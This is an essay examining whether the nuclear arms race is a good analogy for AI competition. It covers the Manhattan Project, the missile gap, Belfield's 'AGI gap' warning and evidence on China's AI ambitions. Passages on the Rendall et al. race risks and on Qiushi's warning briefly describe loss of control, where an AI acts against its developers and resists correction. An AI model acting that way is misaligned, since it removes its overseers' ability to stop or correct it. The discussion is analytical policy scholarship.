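# The nuclear arms race as an analogy for AI development: where it fails and where it holds

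## The two races and why people compare them

In an arms race, rivals build up military power mainly in response to one another. During the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Many people now compare the development of artificial intelligence (AI), especially the rivalry between the United States and China, to that race, and they draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

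In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, listed this first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. The report proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also called for the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, to give the project national priority.

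Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The Commission's definition also included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. That is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be a bigger prize than AI that works as well as a good employee, and much harder to supervise.

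Eighteen months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had announced a one-sentence statement with a very different emphasis. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as professors from Chinese universities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so the statement was hardly a call to stop building AI. But the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and asked for the same effort on AI. People who want both countries to halt AI development start from similar premises.

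### The nuclear race

The U.S. Department of Energy's *History* begins its timeline with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. During the Second World War, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each decided to build an atomic bomb. According to the history chapter *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, fear of a German bomb drove the British and American work, though Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. Britain joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner in 1943. By August 1945 the United States had two bombs ready, and President Harry Truman used them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme.

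In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. The atomic bombing of Japan in the summer of 1945 is an example. According to the chapter, Truman mainly wanted to force Japan's surrender and, secondarily, to gain leverage over Stalin, but Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. The example is imperfect because Truman's motives were mixed, as motives probably are in most real cases.

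The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible (Council on Foreign Relations, *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). When Truman (1949) told the public that September, he recalled that the American, British and Canadian leaders had earlier declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons, and he repeated his government's support for enforceable international control. Four months later he decided to step up work on hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

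The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Cold War* (2014) describes what followed as the largest construction project in peacetime history, with new plants from South Carolina to Texas. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the Soviet stockpile grew from 5 to about 1,600. The U.S. Department of Energy dates the first thermonuclear test to 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union had a thermonuclear device by August 1953. In March 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what the scientists had expected.

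By 1960 both countries also had long-range missiles, on land and in submarines. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from the United States. The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the 13 days from 16 to 28 October as a time on the brink of nuclear war. Under the deal that ended the crisis, described in UNC's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the United States promised never to invade Cuba and dismantled its own launch sites in Turkey. The Turkish concession stayed secret for over two decades. Messages had travelled so slowly during the crisis that the two governments afterwards set up a hotline. Eventually each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD).

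The build-up continued for another generation. The explosive power that the nuclear states could deliver in a first strike peaked in the early 1980s at more than 15,000 megatons, equivalent to over a million Hiroshima bombs, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and was roughly 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues write that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, and that it continues only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling weapons they had already retired, although officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements.

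The world total of nuclear warheads is likely to start rising again in the coming years, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. The security dilemma now involves more countries, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the great powers protect their own security in ways that deepen the general sense of insecurity.

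### The AI race

The AI contest is much younger. It became a public matter in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within months. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two races. One is among about five leading American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The other is between the United States and China, which has its own competing companies.

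In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. These companies compete for customers and capital. Ferguson's column appeared the week Anthropic filed plans for a public offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Chinese companies make the best models whose weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. These models are some months behind the leading American ones.

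Private firms do most AI development, a large departure from the government-run Manhattan Project. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that firms produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. They also report that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed for such models, which helps explain why people speak of a two-country race.

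American leaders speak of an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples: the Commission's report, a call by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, and President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Part of the urgency comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. If that happened, a lead of a few months might become very large. Some writers think that whoever reached superintelligence first could take over the world. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

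Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. A country might lose it, or the race might set off a war, both familiar worries from earlier arms races. The third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, and governments can misjudge their rivals, but the weapons have no aims of their own. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, much of the talk of a race applies to only one of the countries said to be racing.

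### What an analogy can prove

People who argue from analogy infer that a new case will turn out like an earlier one because the two share certain features. This works only if the shared features are the ones that produced the earlier outcome, so even many similarities between two technologies are not enough if they differ in a feature that produced it.

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on scarce inputs. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make on an industrial scale. An advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few actors can assemble. Klyman and Piliero call this similarity fortunate for anyone who hopes to control both technologies, and the inference seems sound as far as it goes. Scarce inputs helped governments watch and obstruct bomb-making, so scarce chips give some reason to think that governments could watch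 the training of the largest models.

Intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, whereas a released AI model is a file that anyone can copy. Nuclear power stations can also run without bomb-grade fuel, so inspectors can check whether a country is enriching uranium beyond what they need. AI has no comparable threshold between peaceful and dangerous uses, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments have had relative success in slowing the spread of the bomb, but this is weak evidence about whether they could slow the spread of AI models already in circulation.

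Counting similarities will not settle the question either. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences, and judge the differences more significant. Other writers dispute two of the similarities: that both technologies led to arms races and that both can cause mutual assured destruction.

The comparison also depends on which part of nuclear history a writer picks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to the 2023 extinction statement on this ground. It argues that AI looks less like a sudden nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climatic and social failures that could follow one. With AI, the early failures would include disinformation and eroding trust. The article also argues that treating AI as all-or-nothing repeats a way of thinking that made the nuclear race more dangerous. The objection has some force against the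 statement's imagery, but it doesn't settle how likely the extreme outcomes are.

### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Some cover the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed plans for international control. Others cover strategy between rival powers, or treaties and institutions, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, as a model. Some newer works draw on the safety regulation of nuclear power plants.

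Critics of this work say the two technologies are too different, because AI is largely software with uses across the whole economy, and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not closely similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely. It widens the range of policies people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

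This is a good defence of studying nuclear history. It gives less support to the two camps, because the case for a new Manhattan Project, or for a halt modelled on arms control, depends on the two races being alike in the relevant respects. The review also selected works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so it was likely to find people who think such lessons exist. Several of them do caution, according to Hatz, that there was only one nuclear race and nobody can rerun it to learn which features kept the peace.

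Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is not a specific weapon. Many prefer to call it a "technology race", and one study compares it to the Space Race, in which prestige drove much of the spending. Scholars make an exception for military AI, where rivals may well build systems in response to each other's. The evidence for this consensus is limited. It comes mainly from a 2019 paper by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, and Ferguson uses "arms race" without hesitation. The distinction is still sound, because two armies automating their drones in response to each other are arming against a rival, unlike an American company that releases a better chatbot to win customers from another.

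### The claims inside the comparison

People who compare AI development to the nuclear arms race are making several claims at once, some of which may be true and others false.

- A rival is racing. Fear of Germany drove the first atomic projects, and fear of China now plays that part in American arguments.
- The prize is a weapon, or something that gives its owner a weapon's power over others.
- Neither side can afford to hold back, because the other would go ahead anyway.
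- The danger comes from an enemy's attack. Loss of control would be a different kind of danger, since it could strike the country that built the system.
- Deterrence can keep the peace between rivals who both have the technology, or who are both close to it.
- Agreements are possible, even between governments that distrust each other, and each side can check that the other is keeping them.

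## Szilard, Einstein and the missile gap

The United States hurried to build a weapon in the 1940s, and again in the late 1950s, because it believed a dictatorship was ahead. The first rival was Germany, which never made a serious attempt at an atomic bomb. The second was the Soviet Union, which had a handful of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) when American forecasters expected well over a hundred. Haydn Belfield, who studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that both efforts were based on a mistake and that people working on AI could repeat it. Several of his details are wrong, but a narrower version of his main point holds.

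### The letter of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If one nuclear reaction released neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the process would sustain itself and give off enormous energy. Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible, and he kept the idea secret for six years.

In the winter of 1938–39 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, with help from their exiled colleague Lise Meitner, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split when neutrons hit them. Within a year and a half, according to the historian Mark Walker, physicists knew that this fission released energy and more neutrons. A chain reaction was possible after all, and Germans had discovered fission. Szilard, by then a refugee in the United States, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939.

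Szilard and Einstein asked Roosevelt for little, and did not propose that the United States build a bomb. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that a chain reaction in uranium now looked almost certain to work, and that very powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A boat might carry one into a port and destroy it, but the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments, from private donors if need be. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

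Later writers often exaggerate Einstein's role, and the exaggeration has become part of the analogy with AI. Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, says that Einstein urged the United States to begin work on its own atomic weapons. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, says that Einstein and Szilard encouraged a weapons programme that would beat Germany's, then compares the Manhattan Project's scientists with today's AI developers.

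Alexander Sachs, an economist close to Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt responded by setting up a Uranium Committee and providing $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Library of Congress (2020) records that in November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. Progress after that was slow. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the committee thought atomic bombs feasible in theory but unlikely any time soon.

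The push for an American bomb project came from Britain. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a short memorandum how a uranium bomb could function. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they took it to the British government because they feared that German scientists might have the same idea. The MAUD committee took up the question, but Frisch and Peierls could only advise it because they were refugees. In the summer of 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. The physicist Mark Oliphant took this conclusion to the United States, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, removed the work from the Uranium Committee's control.

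Roosevelt approved a bomb programme that October, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. It cost about $2 billion, took roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, and employed about 125,000 people by mid-1944.

Fear of Germany alone got the physicists $6,000. The large sums came only after a technical finding that a bomb was within reach, which fear of Germany then made urgent. Historians still disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital" because it led to the Uranium Committee. Wellerstein thinks very little would have changed without it, and the two-year stall supports his view. He says it became famous because the government slipped copies into its official account of the project after the war, expecting that few people would argue with a celebrated pacifist who had apparently thought the bomb necessary.

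### What Germany was doing

The German Army Ordnance Office took over the country's uranium work in September 1939, and its scientists, the "Uranium Club", first met on 16 September, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Over the next two years, a few dozen researchers studied isotope separation and built model reactors, making modest progress. Walker points out that Germany was winning its campaigns quickly and did not appear to need a powerful new weapon. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, Army Ordnance judged that the research could not influence the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian agency.

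Belfield writes that in June 1942 Hitler decided against pursuing an atomic bomb for three reasons: it would take three or four years and so come too late, the war needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The first two reasons fit what historians have found, but the decision was more gradual. The army had stepped back from the project months earlier. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced in June that a bomb was futile and turned to the V-2 rocket. Speer nevertheless continued to support small-scale uranium research.

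Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never had a bomb programme to cancel. Nobody there wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for committing large resources. Popp and colleagues estimate that the whole German nuclear effort cost about 10 million marks, roughly as much as the electricity for one American enrichment plant.

Walker gives the German scientists more credit. He considers the German and American projects comparable, with similar results, until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began building factories and the war made research in Germany harder. If he is right, the Americans had a real competitor until about the time they sped up. Even Popp and colleagues allow that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a determined programme by mid-1940, although they think success very unlikely.

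The Allies learned all this gradually. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that its physicists were as capable and determined as his own. The warning also helped his case for a bigger programme.

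German scientific journals, available in libraries, were better evidence than Compton's assumption. Popp and colleagues report that the journals carried some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. Peierls went through the journals for the British in the first years of the war and was reassured by what he found. The Americans probably never studied them systematically. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, cautioned that one German paper might be a deception, and because of that risk no careful intelligence officer would have relied on open publications alone.

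By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and he could not accept it as final while definite possibilities remained. That November Samuel Goudsmit, chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. The capture of German scientists and materials the next spring removed the remaining doubt.

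### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to keep Hitler from using a bomb unopposed. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat already doubted that the Germans could build a bomb first, but he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) that he stayed in case they found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason.

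Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. The most frequent answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Rotblat could not make his own case to them at the time. Belfield, following a book by the former nuclear-war planner Daniel Ellsberg, reports that officials silenced him by threatening to deport him. Rotblat remembered instead that security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He recalled that their chief conceded it was worthless but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

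Szilard also changed his mind. According to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, he and Einstein tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, when Germany was close to surrender, but Roosevelt died before it could take place. Truman sent Szilard to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who was eager to use the bomb. In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition, which never reached Truman. They asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision himself. They also warned that once rival powers had such weapons, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

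Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail (quoted in Lipscombe). But nobody could have known that in August 1939, when the German army had not yet taken over the research.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. On 7 November a panel of experts delivered the *Gaither Report* (1957) to President Dwight Eisenhower. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to attack the bombers of Strategic Air Command, which would be "almost completely vulnerable" under existing plans. Those bombers were the main American means of retaliation, so if a surprise attack could destroy most of them, the Soviet Union could strike safely, or get its way by threatening to.

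The Security Resources Panel (1957), as the group was formally called, recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. It also wanted bombers ready to take off within minutes and fallout shelters across the country. Its members wrote that they had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet aims were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone with a more reassuring view.

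Forecasts of Soviet missile strength were high. In the summer of 1958, Ellsberg was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He recalled estimates from that summer that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compare the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers that later analysis produced.

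| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

These forecasts were calm by the standards of the time. In December 1957 the agencies had thought that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash" basis. In August 1959 a panel of outside specialists noted that the Soviet Union had conducted only 15 ICBM tests since the panel's previous meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that the pace was "deliberate". In January 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do, not just what they could do. This did not persuade the senators who questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, a week later,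 in what Parkinson and Potter call the roughest missile-gap hearing on record.

The forecasters had very little evidence. In February 1960 they had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted a year earlier of mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts had accepted the boast as fact in a June 1959 paper. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) describes how the Soviets moved missile equipment at night, harassed Western observers and used false postal addresses to hide where missile crews lived.

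This estimate, dated 7 June 1961, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of that year at 50 to 100, though the analysts wrote that they lacked conclusive evidence on deployment. Belfield, again following Ellsberg, mistakenly writes that it revealed that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the estimate's figure was "probably too high". On 21 September, after the first firm identification of launch complexes, the agencies cut it sharply, to between 10 and 25, in an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and kept its figure at about 50, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force.

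The number four comes from later analysis. A 1963 estimate published by the State Department confirms that the Soviets deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one complex. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, by Ellsberg's count, so the gap was about ten to one in America's favour.

A similar scare over bombers preceded the missile gap. Belfield notes that between 1954 and 1957, American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States enlarged its own fleet. The Soviets had about 30 of the feared M-4 model in 1956 and built only 93 in all.

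### Belfield's argument

The people who pressed for these programmes were able and sincere. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join the generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect from it. Belfield finds the same urgency and sense of mission among people who worry about AI. He fears that they will one day believe there is an "AGI gap", in which a rival, most likely China, has perhaps a one-in-ten chance or better of reaching AGI first. They would then campaign for a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he put at about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, the sprint would mainly speed up the arrival of a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe.

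Belfield draws three lessons. First, people should be highly confident that the rival has begun a sprint before calling for one. They can look for signs such as government spending, the use of computing power, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Second, they should be wary when officials insist on secrecy, which can protect a false belief and isolate those who doubt it. Third, scientists should not give up their influence too easily, because neither programme could have succeeded without them.

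The wartime record supports his advice about publications. German physicists kept publishing because they had no crash programme to hide. Physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing and inferred that the United States had a large project. Rotblat's enforced silence is good evidence for the warning about secrecy. In the missile case, though, Soviet secrecy did more of the damage than American secrecy. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have, and more openness in Washington would not have helped analysts learn how many he had.

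Belfield's claims about cause and effect are shakier. He thinks it plausible that the scientists' advocacy brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. This is possible, but Wellerstein warns that nobody can change one variable in the past and know what would have followed. Belfield also gives the letter to Roosevelt more weight than its meagre results justify. The memorandum from Birmingham is a better example, since it was also written out of fear of Germany and did lead to the American programme.

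He writes that the belief in a missile gap prompted an American sprint, but the American programme was already under way. The United States had tried and failed to fly its Atlas ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded with its own, and the Gaither panel took a planned force of 80 missiles as its starting point. The scare may have enlarged and hurried the programme.

According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets chose to deploy few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one. Belfield therefore oversimplifies in saying that they decided against a build-up in 1958. By October 1963 they had more than 100 operational ICBM launchers. They already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. The United States did have a competitor, although the forecasters were badly wrong about how many missiles the Soviets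 would deploy and when.

Belfield also suggests that an American speech on 21 October 1961, which revealed that Washington had seen through the Soviet bluff, provoked the largest nuclear test in history nine days later. The speech is unlikely to have been the cause, because Cabell had told the White House more than six weeks before it that the Soviets might soon test a bomb of record size.

### Starting and continuing

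Belfield grants that the scientists of 1939 to 1942 were arguably right to act on what they knew. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which had excellent physicists and controlled the Czech uranium mines. Germany's interest in heavy water, a material useful in reactors, was another warning sign. The New York Review of Books notes that Allied scientists had good reasons to worry that they were behind. Even a modest probability of a German bomb was enough to justify starting, because Hitler might have won the war if Germany alone had built one, whereas if only the Allies built one, they would have wasted money and brought a terrible weapon into the world early.

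The United States has also underestimated its rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. A country that had learned only Belfield's lesson might have been slow to take that programme seriously. Belfield chose his cases because the fear was false, so they cannot show how often such fears are false. He has said he would like someone to study whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. He suspects they do, because armed services and contractors gain from alarming estimates. The missile gap fits this suspicion. The Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles, consistently gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy favoured low ones.

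Continuing the Manhattan Project is harder to defend than starting it, because the original reason for it had gone by the end of 1944. Popp and colleagues hold that its cost and momentum were by then too great for stopping to be a possibility, which explains the decision but does little to justify it. The war against Japan might have justified continuing, but that would have been a different decision, because the project had begun as a way to deter a German bomb and was now preparing one for use against a country that had none. A reader of Belfield's essay objected, it seems rightly, that if the start was reasonable, the tragedy was the work that continued after the German threat had ended, rather than Einstein's letter.

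The missile programme is a more mixed case. After September 1961 little remained of the argument for an emergency build-up, and Belfield points out that the United States did not slow down. But the Soviets were by then building better missiles, so there was still an argument for the United States to have some missiles.

In both cases people rechecked whether the rival was racing. British intelligence had a good answer about Germany by the end of 1943, and by August 1959 the outside specialists had seen that the Soviet missile programme was not a crash effort. But nobody had decided in advance what the United States would do if the rival was not racing. Groves wanted to continue as long as there was any doubt about Germany, and he still continued after the doubt ended.

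## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

When the U.S.-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that its evidence was threadbare. Whether he was right depends on what "racing" means. Some people mean that Chinese companies compete with American ones, or that the government wants China to lead the world in AI. Others mean that the Chinese state is sprinting to superintelligence so that it can dominate other countries. Only a state sprint would resemble what Szilard feared from Germany, but people often cite competition or ambition as evidence of one.

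Chinese companies do compete with American ones. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Zhou Li (周力, 2026) in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*. DeepSeek and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) have released strong models too. All three companies let anyone download their models' weights, and the models cost a fraction of the price of comparable American ones.

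In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*, a plan for the electronics industry that Beijing published in September 2026 calls for much more computing power and, by 2030, for chips, advanced computers and other products with an overwhelming edge over foreign rivals.

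### Evidence against a sprint

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, examines the story that China is racing to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). The story could still be true, so what Chinese leaders write and do matters more than who promotes it.

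In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They did not deny that the United States and China were rivals.

Chinese policy documents fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Beijing wants AI in use across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, but on AGI the planners promise only to "explore development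 paths". Kumari points out in *Beyond AI* that they also list quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion among the industries of the future.

A government could keep a sprint out of its published plans, so its handling of chips is better evidence than the plans are. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power. The city of Beijing has instead been giving companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report summarised in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China limited imports of it to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would probably have bought every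 chip it could get. Limiting imports makes more sense if China's government expects a long contest and does not want to depend on its rival's suppliers.

Rendall and colleagues also do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories still publish their methods, whereas American physicists stopped publishing when they were building the bomb.

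### Evidence for one

Despite its interest in applications, China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", according to researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They say it is backing several routes at once: large language models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route. If they are right, filling factories and cities with robots is also a way of working towards AGI.

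This is a good answer to the claim that the AI+ Initiative proves China is indifferent to superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that China is rushing to build it. The Manhattan Project also pursued several methods at once, but it had the money to build a factory for each. According to enikos.gr, state-guided Chinese funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. But the Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, and President Xi Jinping has told researchers and executives that China must use its ability to concentrate resources on major projects. Sums of that size could pay for a rush to superintelligence, or for the robots, hospitals and classrooms that Xi talks about.

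Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Such systems could start an intelligence explosion. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's picture of sceptical advisers may therefore be going out of date. But *Qiushi* presented superintelligence as a danger rather than a prize, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

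China's armed forces are also interested in AGI. In January 2025, their newspaper published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" in a regular column on AI and war, according to *PLA Daily translation*. Any army would be negligent not to think about AGI, so the article is weak evidence that China has a programme to build it.

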